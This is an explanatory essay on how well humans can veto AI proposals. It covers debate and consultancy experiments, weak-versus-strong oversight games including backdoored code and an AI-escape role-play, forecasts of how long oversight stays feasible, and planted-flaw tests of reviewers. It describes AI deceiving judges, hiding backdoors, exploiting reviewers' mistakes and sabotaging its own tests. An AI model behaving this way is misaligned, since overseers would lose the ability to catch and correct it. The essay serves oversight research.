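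Consultancy changed the judges' average accuracy only slightly because two large changes nearly cancelled out. Accuracy rose from 62% to 84% when the consultant argued for the right answer, and fell from 61% to 37% when it argued for the wrong one. Judges usually followed the advice in both cases, though less often when it was wrong. In the veto model's terms, wrong advice cut the judges' catch rate by about two-fifths, and right advice cut their false-refusal rate from 38% to 16%.

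Debate reduced this problem because a second AI could object. Among judges with mainstream views, 8.6% of debates changed a judge's right answer to a wrong one, compared with 22.9% of consultancies. But these judges had lived through the pandemic and had probably heard some of the arguments before, and the claims were short enough for a layperson to understand.

### A gain that starts below chance

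Carro and colleagues chose less familiar subjects for their 2026 experiments with 507 people. The experiments covered ten scientific and technological developments, including quantum computers, lab-grown embryo models and supersonic aircraft. For each one, participants first said which of two general statements they believed. One pair was about whether anyone had built aircraft that could reliably fly faster than sound. Participants then chose between two more specific statements, for instance that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, or that it only funded exploratory research and concluded that such flights weren't viable.

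In the main debate condition, 92 people each read one debate about the specific statements and then chose again. The debaters were two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, which each had three turns of up to 100 words. Before the debate, 38 people (41.3%) chose correctly, and afterwards 53 (57.6%) did. Nineteen people switched to the right answer and four switched to the wrong one.

With two options, random guessing would average 50%. These participants started lower because many were applying a false belief. Carro and colleagues kept roughly equal numbers of people with true and false general beliefs, and wrote each false specific statement to fit the false general one. For example, someone who thinks nobody has built a supersonic aircraft will naturally doubt that a government banned supersonic flights. The 45 people with a false general belief chose correctly 20% of the time, compared with 62% for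 the 47 people with a true one.

Chance probably lowered the starting figure further. Two other groups in the study, with a similar mix of beliefs, started at about 51%. If the debate group started with unusually many wrong answers by chance, some of its improvement may have been a return to normal.

The final score is also not far above 50%. Random guessing on all 92 answers would get 46 right on average, and 53 or more right about 9% of the time. The experiment is therefore fairly good evidence that debate corrected some mistakes, but weak evidence that people who have read a debate do better than chance. Participants who began with a false general belief were still right only 44% of the time.

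A veto would be of limited use if the reviewer were right 57.6% of the time about both harmful and good proposals. If 1% of proposals are harmful, this veto is worth having only when a harmful proposal does between about 73 and 135 times as much harm as a good one does good. For the careful reviewer in the earlier worked example, the range was about 6 to 470.

Consultancy did not help. The 80 people who questioned a single AI went from 51.3% correct to 48.8%, while their average confidence rose from 57 to 73 on a scale of 100. After a debate, confidence rose less, from 58 to 68. The final scores for debate and consultancy differ by about nine points, which could easily be chance in groups of this size. The stronger evidence for debate is that people who read one answered more accurately afterward than they had before.

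### Votes and conversations

Human judges scored highest when their answers were combined. Carro and colleagues sorted 216 people who had read debates in three of the experiments into 72 groups of three. The members of each group had read about the same question but never spoke to one another. A simple majority vote was right in 43.1% of groups before the debates and 62.5% afterwards. Giving more weight to the votes of people who felt more confident raised these figures to 45.8% and 65.3%.

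The weighted vote was right in 47 of the 72 groups. Coin tosses would do that well less than 1% of the time, so this result is easier to distinguish from guessing than the score for individuals. In the veto model, a panel that was right 65.3% of the time about both kinds of proposal would be useful if the harm from a harmful proposal was between about 53 and 186 times the benefit of a good one. The panel is a considerable improvement on one reader, but it takes three people's time.

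After a debate, people's confidence was informative about their accuracy. In the pooled data, people who rated their confidence at 85 or more were right 75% of the time, though only about 28% of judgements were that confident. An organisation could act on confident verdicts and refer the rest to someone else. It would need to be careful about how people became confident, though, because a single AI adviser raised confidence without improving accuracy.

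Discussion was less useful than voting. In another experiment, people read the debate and then discussed the question in a chat room with two to four participants and a neutral coordinator. Their accuracy was 63.0% before the discussion and 62.2% after it, but their confidence rose by about five points. A review board that meets to discuss an AI's proposal might do better to collect its members' votes first.

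Participants could probably have settled these factual questions by searching the web, which the rules forbade. Carro and colleagues wrote the statements themselves and didn't have experts verify them. They also acknowledge that the difficulty comes from unfamiliar facts rather than long chains of reasoning, so the results provide little evidence about plans that people can't follow even when they have the facts.

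### Different mistakes, until the AI helps

Shi and colleagues studied tasks closer to real oversight. They collected 35,613 judgements from 416 people on 3,957 items. For some items, people judged whether a household robot should carry out or refuse a task, whether an AI's last message was deceptive, or whether the record of an AI agent's work showed sabotage. Other items tested facts, reasoning or cultural knowledge. At least three people rated each item in each condition, and the most common answer counted as the group's verdict. Some items had two options and others needed a free answer, so no single chance level applies to the whole set.

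Without help, people's verdicts were right on 62.5% of items, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 was right on 65.3%. Only the people were right on 12.7% of items, and only Sonnet was right on 15.5%. Someone who always knew which of the two to believe would have scored 78.0%. This is encouraging for human vetoes, because a reviewer can catch some of an AI's errors without being more accurate than it overall.

On one set of robot tasks that specified the objects and actions, for example, people correctly refused 48 unsafe tasks that Sonnet would have accepted, while Sonnet correctly refused only two that people would have accepted. People also refused 15 safe tasks that Sonnet rightly accepted, and accepted only one safe task that Sonnet wrongly refused. They were more cautious than Sonnet, which is often useful in someone with a veto.

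People did much worse at recognising deception. On the test items that asked whether an AI's message was deceptive, they were right 46.9% of the time and Sonnet 46.6%, both slightly worse than a coin toss. Shi and colleagues had chosen sets of items because AI models found them hard, so these scores don't show how often people would miss deception in everyday use.

Shi and colleagues also tested two kinds of AI help. In one, Sonnet offered up to three possible answers in random order, with a short reason for each. In the other, Gemini 3 Flash split the question into smaller ones, answered those it was confident about, and left the rest for the person. Overall accuracy hardly changed, at 61.7% with Sonnet and 64.5% with Gemini. But on questions that Sonnet got wrong when it worked alone, people's accuracy fell from 36.7% without help to 20.6% with it. On questions that Gemini got wrong, it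 fell from 36.2% to 21.8%. On questions that the AI got right, people's accuracy rose by 7.3 points with Sonnet and 11.5 points with Gemini.

One of the deception items shows how this happens. A user asks which statistic about eating disorders applies to them, and the AI picks the one for men. The user then asks about their gender, and the AI replies that it has no information about it. All three people who worked without help called the reply deceptive. Sonnet's suggested answers included the right one, but also the argument that the reply was truthful. Two of the three people who saw these suggestions decided the reply was honest.

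Offering alternatives was meant to prevent this, but when Sonnet's preferred answer was wrong and another on its list was right, people who picked from the list chose the right one only 11% of the time on the deception items, even though they couldn't see which answer Sonnet preferred. Gemini's method was meant to leave the hard parts to people, but on the cultural questions Gemini answered 96% of the smaller questions itself, so people mostly reviewed its answers.

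Shi and colleagues call these comparisons observational. They ran each condition as a separate study, and their records don't establish that they assigned people at random, so the groups may have differed in ability or care. Only 11 people judged the robot tasks unaided. Neither helper had web search, while the AIs used for comparison could search on two of the sets, so the advice people saw sometimes differed from the answer used to sort the items.

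Earlier studies make it more plausible that the advice itself was responsible. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), people who saw an AI's verdict, evidence and reasoning did significantly worse than unaided people when the AI was wrong. But the effect isn't universal. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) reports a test on 122 items about which the AI was unsure. Seeing the AI's two most likely answers raised people's accuracy by 17 points where the AI was right and made no significant difference where it was wrong.

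Jain and colleagues also found that people relied on the AI more sensibly when they saw search results and evidence without its verdict. This setup would be hard to copy exactly in a veto, because the reviewer can already see from the proposal which action the AI recommends. But a second AI could supply evidence about the proposal without recommending approval or rejection, or the reviewer could record her own view of the problem before she sees the proposal.

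### Higher accuracy with a lower catch rate

The veto model can be applied to the Gemini results if each of Gemini's answers is treated as a proposal and each wrong answer as a harmful one. The catch rate is the share of wrong answers people corrected, and the false-refusal rate is the share of right answers they replaced with wrong ones. This catch rate is slightly too low for items with more than two options, because people could reject a wrong answer and still choose another wrong one. As in the earlier worked example, suppose that 1% of proposals are harmful, a good proposal has value 1, and a harmful one has value −*L*.

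| | Without help | With Gemini's smaller questions |
|---|---|---|
| Catch rate | 36% | 22% |
| False-refusal rate | 22% | 11% |
| Share of all verdicts that are right | 77% | 88% |
| Average value of a proposal when *L* is 50 | 0.45 | 0.49 |
| Average value of a proposal when *L* is 100 | 0.13 | 0.10 |
| Values of *L* for which the veto is worth having | about 61 to 120 | about 50 to 113 |

With help, people give the right verdict 88% of the time instead of 77%, yet they stop far fewer of the harmful proposals. Overall accuracy rises because 99% of proposals are good and people refuse fewer of those. An organisation that measured only accuracy would conclude that its reviewers had improved, but they do better with help only if the harm from a harmful proposal is less than about 79 times the benefit of a good one.

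The robot tasks resemble a veto more closely, because people choose whether to accept or refuse a plan. People refused 89.7% of the unsafe plans with detailed instructions when they had no help, 84.9% with Gemini's questions, and 81.2% with Sonnet's suggestions. With help, they also accepted more of the safe plans. If *L* is 50, Sonnet's help would have to reduce false refusals by about 4 percentage points to make up for the extra harm, which is plausible. If *L* is 500, it would have to reduce them by 43 points, which is possible only if the reviewer would refuse nearly half of all good proposals without help.

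Shi and colleagues also tried to combine human and AI answers automatically, for example by using the human answer whenever the AI was unsure. Across 260 configurations, even the best rule for each one gave answers that were on average 0.3 points less accurate than those of the people or the AI alone, whichever was better. People often knew something the AI didn't, but nobody found a reliable way to tell when.

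### What nobody has tested

None of these experiments tested a human judge against an AI that was far more capable than the judge and trying to mislead them for its own ends. Carro and colleagues say that no current experiment can fully reproduce the situation that oversight research is meant to address. In the assistance studies, the AI's false statements were usually just mistakes. In the debates and consultancies, the AI argued for false statements because researchers had told it to, and it had no plan that depended on the outcome.

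The AIs also didn't choose which falsehood to argue for, because Carro and colleagues assigned each debater a statement. They note that their results describe average cases rather than the worst ones a dishonest AI could find. An AI that knew which mistakes a particular reviewer tends to make could pick cases where she was likely to make them, and the earlier arithmetic suggests that this could bring her catch rate close to zero. Training an AI on human approval, as Wen and co-authors did, moves it partway toward exploiting reviewers' mistakes, but that is different from an AI studying one person and planning around her.

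As AI becomes more capable, testing how well people can judge it also becomes harder. Sandwiching depends on experts who know better than the AI, and fewer people will meet that standard. Researchers can still use questions whose answers a computer can verify, or plant a flaw in a piece of work and see whether people find it. Neither method covers kinds of harm that no person has thought of and no program can detect.

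The experiments may also understate how well people would do in practice. Most participants were members of the public who spent a few minutes on a subject they didn't know, with little to lose if they were wrong. No study described here tested experienced professionals judging proposals in their own field, with their usual tools and colleagues, after practice at catching an AI's mistakes. TenneT's operators would be suitable for such a trial. Researchers could add switching plans with hidden faults to the ones the operators already review, and count how many of the faulty plans they refuse with and without an AI's help.

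## How wide the window is, in capability and in time

Nobody can yet test people against an AI far more capable than they are, but researchers can have a weak AI model oversee a much stronger one and count how often the weak one fails. Engels and colleagues did this in April 2025 with four games. In each, the Guard oversees and the Houdini tries to get past it. Mafia is a party game in which villagers try to identify a secret enemy among them. In Debate, the Guard judges an argument between two Houdinis. In Backdoor Code, it inspects programs for hidden behaviour. Wargames is a role-play about an AI trying to escape from the company that built it.

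The models played both roles, so each has two ratings per game. These are Elo ratings, a system from chess that turns the difference between two players into a probability of winning. If the Guard's rating is *G* and the Houdini's is *H*, the Guard wins with probability

1 / (1 + 10^((*H* − *G*)/400))

A Guard's chance of winning falls gradually as its opponent gets stronger, from 50% when they are equal to 24% when the Guard is 200 points behind, 9% at 400 and 1% at 800. If human oversight weakens in the same way, the upper edge of the window depends on how low a catch rate is acceptable given the stakes, as in the simple model of a veto.

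### How general ability becomes skill at oversight

Engels and colleagues measured general ability using ratings from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on which of two models gave the better answer. They expected skill at a particular game to depend on general ability in three phases. Below a threshold *g*₁, a player is hopeless at the game, and slightly more general ability makes no difference. Between *g*₁ and a higher threshold *g*₂, each extra point of general ability adds *α* points to the game rating. Above *g*₂, the player is as good at the game as anyone can be, and the rating stops rising.

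One test of this idea used a counting game. Two players take turns adding between 1 and 4 to a running count, and whoever says 21 wins. The winning method is to leave the count at 1, 6, 11 or 16. When language models wrote programs to play the game, the programs' ratings roughly followed the three phases. Once a model had found the method, more intelligence gave it no further advantage.

A ceiling like this helps overseers if people can reach it, because no AI can then outperform them at that task. Checking a proof with Lean may work this way, because a sound proof checker doesn't get easier to fool as AI gets better at mathematics. But nobody knows of a similar ceiling for judging whether a plan does serious harm.

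The value of *α* differed between the games. In Mafia, general ability helped models in both roles, but it helped the villagers more than their enemy. In Wargames and on the main set of Debate questions, it helped the Guard and did little for the Houdini. In Backdoor Code, it helped the Houdini more. Stronger Houdinis were more likely to write a backdoor that worked, but their working backdoors were no more likely to get past the Guard, so this result is weak evidence that AI improves at hiding flaws faster than overseers improve at finding them.

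Engels and colleagues then estimated how often oversight would succeed against a Houdini 400 points above the Guard in general ability. The estimates are 51.7% for Debate, 13.5% for Mafia, 10.0% for Backdoor Code and 9.4% for Wargames. Debate's higher figure does not show that oversight works better there, because a judge who tossed a coin would be right 50% of the time, while random play almost never wins the other games.

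A reviewer who was right about 51.7% of harmful proposals and 51.7% of good ones would have a nearly useless veto. If 1% of proposals are harmful, the veto is worth having only when a harmful proposal does about 92 to 106 times as much harm as a good one does good. The figures for the other games are harder to apply, because winning a whole game of Mafia is not the same as catching one harmful proposal.

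### One large step or several small ones

Those estimates allow for nested oversight, the chain of checks described earlier. Smaller steps are easier, but every one has to succeed, so the overall chance of success is the product of the chances at each step. Engels and colleagues worked out when the easier steps make up for the extra chances to fail.

The simplest case is a game in which each point of general ability adds one point to both roles. Let *D* be the general gap between the first overseer and the final system, *n* the number of equal steps, and *a* the head start, meaning the number of points by which a Guard outscores a Houdini of the same general ability. The chain then succeeds with probability

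[1 + 10^((*D*/*n* − *a*)/400)]^(−*n*)

The table gives the results for a gap of 800 points.

| Guard's head start | 1 step | 2 steps | 4 steps | 8 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 0.8% | 0.3% | 0.03% |
| 400 | 9% | 25% | 33% | 27% |
| 800 | 50% | 83% | 88% | 87% |

Engels and colleagues prove that when the overseer has no head start, crossing the gap in a single step works better than dividing it. With a head start of 400 points, four steps raise the chance of success from 9% to 33%, but eight are too many. Nested oversight therefore helps most with tasks that already favour the overseer. Finding such a task, such as checking a proof instead of judging an essay, could matter more than adding steps.

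The chain also has to work for each new generation of AI. If each round has a chance *q* of failing irreversibly, the chance that people are still in control after *k* rounds is (1 − *q*)^*k*. The best chain in the table fails 12% of the time. At that rate, with a new round every six months, the chance that people are still in control would drop below half in under three years. Keeping it above 90% for ten years would require a failure rate of about 0.5% per round. For comparison, Engels and colleagues cite an American safety goal for nuclear reactors of less than one core-damage accident per 10,000 years of operation.

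These calculations also assume that the steps are independent, which, as noted earlier, they may not be.

### Why nobody can place people on the scale

Other trials with AI judges suggest that a weak judge's performance does not depend only on the size of the gap. In 2024, *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* tested weak AI judges on a range of tasks, including some where the debaters had no hidden text to reveal. When both sides had the same information, debate did not consistently beat letting the judge answer directly, according to a summary by Carro and colleagues.

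In the 2026 trial by Elasky and colleagues, a critic helped some weak judges but not others, and the capability gap between the stronger model and the judge explained little of this variation. In one pairing, the stronger model solved 73.7% of programming problems and its judge solved 65.2%, and the critic helped. In another, the gap was almost identical (67.7% and 59.0%), but the critic made no measurable difference. The gap was widest on logic puzzles, where the stronger model solved 62.5% and its judge only 12.5%, yet the critic raised the judge's score by 14 points.

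Two conditions described earlier predicted the results better: a critic more accurate than its judge, and a judge that checked the critic's objections. Where both held, judges accepted wrong answers 7 to 10 percentage points less often and rejected right answers about as often as before. In the veto model, this means a higher catch rate with about the same rate of false refusals. However, the widest gaps were all on logic puzzles, so the type of task may explain part of the pattern.

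The best form of help may also depend on how weak the judge is. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, extra rounds of debate helped more when researchers weakened the judge. With one more rebuttal, the model in training was nearly as accurate as under the normal judge. Similarly, the cooperative method of Jiang and colleagues helped the weakest judges but not the stronger ones. It is unclear which of these judges a person most resembles.

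Carro and colleagues provide the most direct evidence that AI judges are poor stand-ins for people. They tested both on debates from the same collection. The human judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. GPT-5.2's rose from 84.8% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that could be chance. So people knew much less about these questions than either model but gained more from the debates. A rating based on judges' prior knowledge would not have predicted the human gain or the difference between the two models.

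People also have no Chatbot Arena rating, because they vote on the models' answers instead of competing. A single rating might describe a person badly, since a grid operator may know far more than a small language model about how substations fail and far less about programming. Engels and colleagues note that their backdoors are often obvious to humans, even though some got past AI Guards.

The human end of the scale, and therefore the width of the window, will remain a guess until researchers measure how well people play the Guard. If professional programmers beat a particular Houdini in 24% of games, for example, they would be 200 points below it at that game. That result would apply only to those programmers and that game, so researchers would need similar measurements for each kind of proposal that people have to approve.

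### From capability to years

If the leading AI systems gain *r* points of capability a year, on any scale with equal steps, a window *w* points wide lasts *w*/*r* years. If help from AI also improves reviewers by *s* points a year, the gap grows more slowly, and the window lasts *w*/(*r* − *s*) years. If *s* is at least as large as *r*, the window doesn't close. Supporters of scalable oversight are in effect hoping that *s* will be large.

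A current estimate of *r* comes from research on AI itself. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested how well AI models design experiments and interpret the results. The model plans the experiments for an AI research task, and a separate coding agent, the same in every run, carries them out on a single H100, a specialised AI chip. If the best human expert needs 20 hours of chip time to reach a certain score and a model needs 10, the model's multiplier is 2. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts for eight tasks and compared the models with the best human attempt at each. Claude Opus 5.5 had a multiplier of 2.3, though the 95% confidence interval runs from 1.15 to 4.37.

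The leading models' multiplier has doubled about every 3.0 months since December 2025. If people can judge the research of an AI that is between one and eight times as efficient as the best expert, that window is three doublings wide and would last nine months at that rate. Opus 5.5 would already have used up 1.2 doublings, leaving about five months. The upper limit of eight is an invented figure, because nobody has measured the real one.

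The same runs also give a much slower rate. Jaffe and Sherburn compared the quality of each model's final result with the expert's, ignoring how long the work took. By this measure, models have doubled their performance every 14.6 months since 2023, with no sign of acceleration. A window three doublings wide on this scale would last about three years and eight months.

The two rates relate to different sources of the comprehension gap, though neither directly measures how quickly AI's work becomes harder to understand. An AI that finds a familiar result in half the time leaves people less time to check it, but doesn't make it harder to check. An AI whose results go further beyond what experts can achieve is more likely to rely on ideas those experts don't have. The faster rate is probably a better guide to the gap in volume and time, and the slower one to the gap in concepts.

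Both rates have serious weaknesses. The estimate of 3.0 months comes from less than a year of data and could plausibly be anywhere from 1.7 to 5.0 months. Jaffe and Sherburn used only eight tasks, chosen to be easy to verify and to give quick feedback, so the results provide little evidence about research that nobody can score. Dividing *w* by *r* also assumes that progress stays steady and that each step of capability makes oversight harder by the same amount.

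People may find it much harder to judge research proposals before anyone has seen the results. Anthropic's TASTE benchmark contains 92 pairs of AI-written proposals for safety research. Human researchers agree with the benchmark's choice of the better proposal an estimated 77% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing, although the benchmark focuses on cases where people tend to agree. If experienced researchers often disagree about which of two honest proposals is better, they may struggle to spot a subtly dishonest one.

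### Forecasts

Forecasters disagree mainly about whether *r* will stay roughly constant. If AI does more of the research that improves AI, progress could speed up, and the better AI could then speed it up further. Dwarkesh Patel, a podcaster, finds this likely in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026). He now thinks that AI as good as the best human AI researchers is at most a couple of years away and possibly only months. He expects AI at least as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030.

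Patel argues that AI has improved fastest at well-defined problems with checkable answers, and that much AI research consists of such problems. A company can try a new training method and measure whether the model improves, without a theory of why. He quotes the philosopher Toby Ord's objection that there is little evidence that AI can ask powerful questions or open up new fields. Patel replies that AI has solved a Millennium Prize problem, one of the most famous open problems in mathematics, without being able to do either.

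He also cites METR, an independent evaluation organisation, which spent three months inside Anthropic. It concluded that the company's progress on well-scoped tasks was twice as fast as a year earlier and that most of the acceleration was probably due to AI. If the rate kept doubling every year, a window *w* points wide would last

log₂(1 + *w* ln 2 / *r*)

years. The window that would have lasted three years and eight months at the slower TasteVal rate would then last about one year and ten months. At the faster rate, nine months would become about seven. Acceleration therefore matters most if the window is wide to begin with.

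Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, doubts that a fixed supply of computer chips and data can sustain such a feedback loop for long. Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, reports that Erdil sees a chance of around 20% that an intelligence explosion will produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. His median date for full automation is 2040. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, puts the same chance above 50% and thinks companies are slightly more likely than not to fully automate AI research in 2027. They agree that even a 20% chance requires a serious plan.

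Such forecasts can depend heavily on a single number. When Jaffe and Sherburn put their estimate into an existing forecasting model, its median date for superintelligence moved from mid-2030 to late 2028. They call the substitution naive because it assumes that their eight tasks reflect research at the leading companies and that the recent trend will continue.

Paul Christiano has argued that checking is usually much easier than making, but he is now worried about the near future. In Patel's interview *Paul Christiano* (2026), he gives a one in three chance that superintelligence able to overthrow the government will arrive within a year if nobody slows down. According to Patel's summary, he expects better grading of AI's work to help for the next few generations of models, but thinks no single current approach has better than even odds of letting people control superintelligence. This is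 one of the few estimates of how long checking will keep working, and it is a judgement about methods rather than a measurement of human reviewers.

None of these forecasts gives a date for the upper edge of the window. Reviewers might lose the ability to judge AI's plans well before AI surpasses every expert, or they might keep it longer in fields where tests and proofs work. If Erdil is right about 2040, people have more time to find out which of these will happen.

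### When companies hand over the research

The veto could also disappear while people are still capable of using it. Pistillo and colleagues describe how companies are handing AI research over to AI agents in three parts: doing the work, reviewing it and deciding what to do next. Companies have nearly handed over the first part and much of the second, but people still make the most consequential decisions. Pistillo and colleagues report that companies expect to complete the handoff between 2027 and 2028, at which point AI would develop its own successors without human authorisation.

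Companies have a strong incentive to go that far because people increasingly slow the process down. Anthropic has reported that its Claude sessions spend around 80% of their time waiting for human input. Without the waiting, the same work would take a fifth of the time if nothing else changed. The more of the process a company automates, the more it gains by removing the remaining human checks, and a company that keeps them may fall behind one that doesn't.

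The amount of work also makes it hard for people to keep up. To solve the Navier–Stokes problem, a Millennium Prize problem about fluid flow, OpenAI ran about 10,000 agents for 88 hours. Pistillo and colleagues estimate that one person would need 3,500 to 4,500 years to read the agents' text full-time. An incident that raised 5,000 alarms would take almost two years to clear at Anthropic's usual rate of about 50 human reviews a week, though the company could presumably work faster in an emergency.

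Even a quick human response can be slow compared with how fast an AI agent acts. In one incident at OpenAI, a monitor raised the alarm within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but the run continued for another two and a half hours before it was stopped. A veto can't prevent what an agent does before it is stopped, however well the reviewer understands the agent's actions.

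Pistillo and colleagues also warn of a "misalignment cycle", in which misaligned AI agents influence the training of their successors or sabotage the tests that would expose them. In the simple model, this would raise the share of harmful proposals. In the earlier worked example, when 1% of proposals are harmful, the careful reviewer's veto is worth having as long as the harm from a bad proposal is less than about 470 times the benefit of a good one. If the share rises to 5%, that limit falls to about 90 times, even though her understanding hasn't changed.

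### Limiting what AI can do

The most direct way to lengthen the window is to slow how fast AI capability grows. In the earlier example, cutting progress from four doublings a year to one would extend the window from nine months to three years. A complete pause extends the window by as long as the pause lasts, and by more if people use the time to improve oversight.

Limiting computing power alone may not achieve this for long. According to Jaffe and Sherburn, doubling a researcher's skill at choosing experiments has the same effect as doubling the computing power for those experiments. If the recent trend continued, a rule that halved the speed of the chips used for experiments would therefore gain about three months. Christiano instead wants companies to pause progress on the algorithms until they can protect their models and research secrets. Otherwise, he argues, China could steal them,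 and the companies could no longer slow down even if they saw their models going wrong.

People can also keep AI within bounds that let them test its plans, as with GridOptions' fixed scope. They then lose the good it could have done outside those bounds, which in AI research might include the most valuable work.

Such limits are hard to set because an AI can do severe damage without being exceptionally capable. Google DeepMind argued in a safety case that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm covertly, partly because doing so would take the stealth of a top human expert. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) disputes this, citing two accidents. In 2012, a faulty software change at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders into the market in 45 minutes and cost the company over $460 million. In 2024, a faulty update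 from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million computers. In both cases, ordinary checks let through a single bad change that involved no stealth. The window may therefore begin at a lower level of capability than developers assume.

According to the review, developers should also say how long a safety case remains valid and what observation would invalidate it. Situational awareness, a model's knowledge of its own circumstances, makes an AI product more useful but can undermine the argument that it is safe. Developers are therefore working to add some of the abilities whose absence the safety case relies on. The same applies to any limit that people set because an AI can't yet do something.

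### Refusing what nobody can explain

Another proposal is to let a decision go ahead only if the person making it can show that she understands it. Barrett and colleagues would have her write a personal understanding statement covering the decision, why she framed the choice as she did, the system and its surroundings, and the argument that the system is safe. Assessors would test her understanding of each with the kinds of task mentioned earlier, such as predicting what would happen in new conditions.

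This requirement would mainly replace guesswork with refusal, without making a difficult plan any easier to judge. In the earlier worked example, when a harmful proposal did 500 times as much harm as a good one did good, the average proposal was worth −2.76 with the struggling reviewer's veto, while refusing everything was worth zero. At lower stakes, the requirement would block more good than harm, so it makes most sense for the few decisions that could do very serious damage.

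It could also push companies towards plans that people can understand. When Barrett and colleagues tried the method on a fictional robotics company, gaps in understanding led them to change the system, the decision and the safety argument. For example, a manager who couldn't judge whether an AI should deploy code on its own might restrict it to changes that engineers can test and reverse. Barrett and colleagues haven't tried their tests on real decision-makers.

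Time is also a problem. In their example, Barrett and colleagues had to consider the delay between detecting a problem and responding to it, growth in the AI's capability while the safety argument was still in force, and code already in products customers had bought. An understanding that was adequate in January might not be in June, so the decision-maker would have to repeat the assessment as the AI changed.

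Companies could test whether their reviewers are still keeping up by planting flaws in AI proposals. Pistillo and colleagues want governments to ask companies what share of deliberately flawed proposals their decision-makers override. American airport security tests screeners similarly, by projecting fake images of weapons onto their X-ray displays. AI companies have had outsiders test their automated monitors in this way, but no one has published a comparable test of the people who review what the monitors flag.

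Repeating such tests every few months could measure how fast the window is shrinking, without anyone having to rate people and AI on a common scale. If reviewers caught 76% of planted flaws one year and 50% the next, with the same false-refusal rate, the gap would have grown by 200 points under the Elo formula. At that pace, they would catch 24% a year later. A company could decide in advance at what catch rate it would stop approving such proposals. The results would probably be too optimistic, because people who suspect a test pay more attention and a misaligned AI may hide flaws better than the people who plant them.
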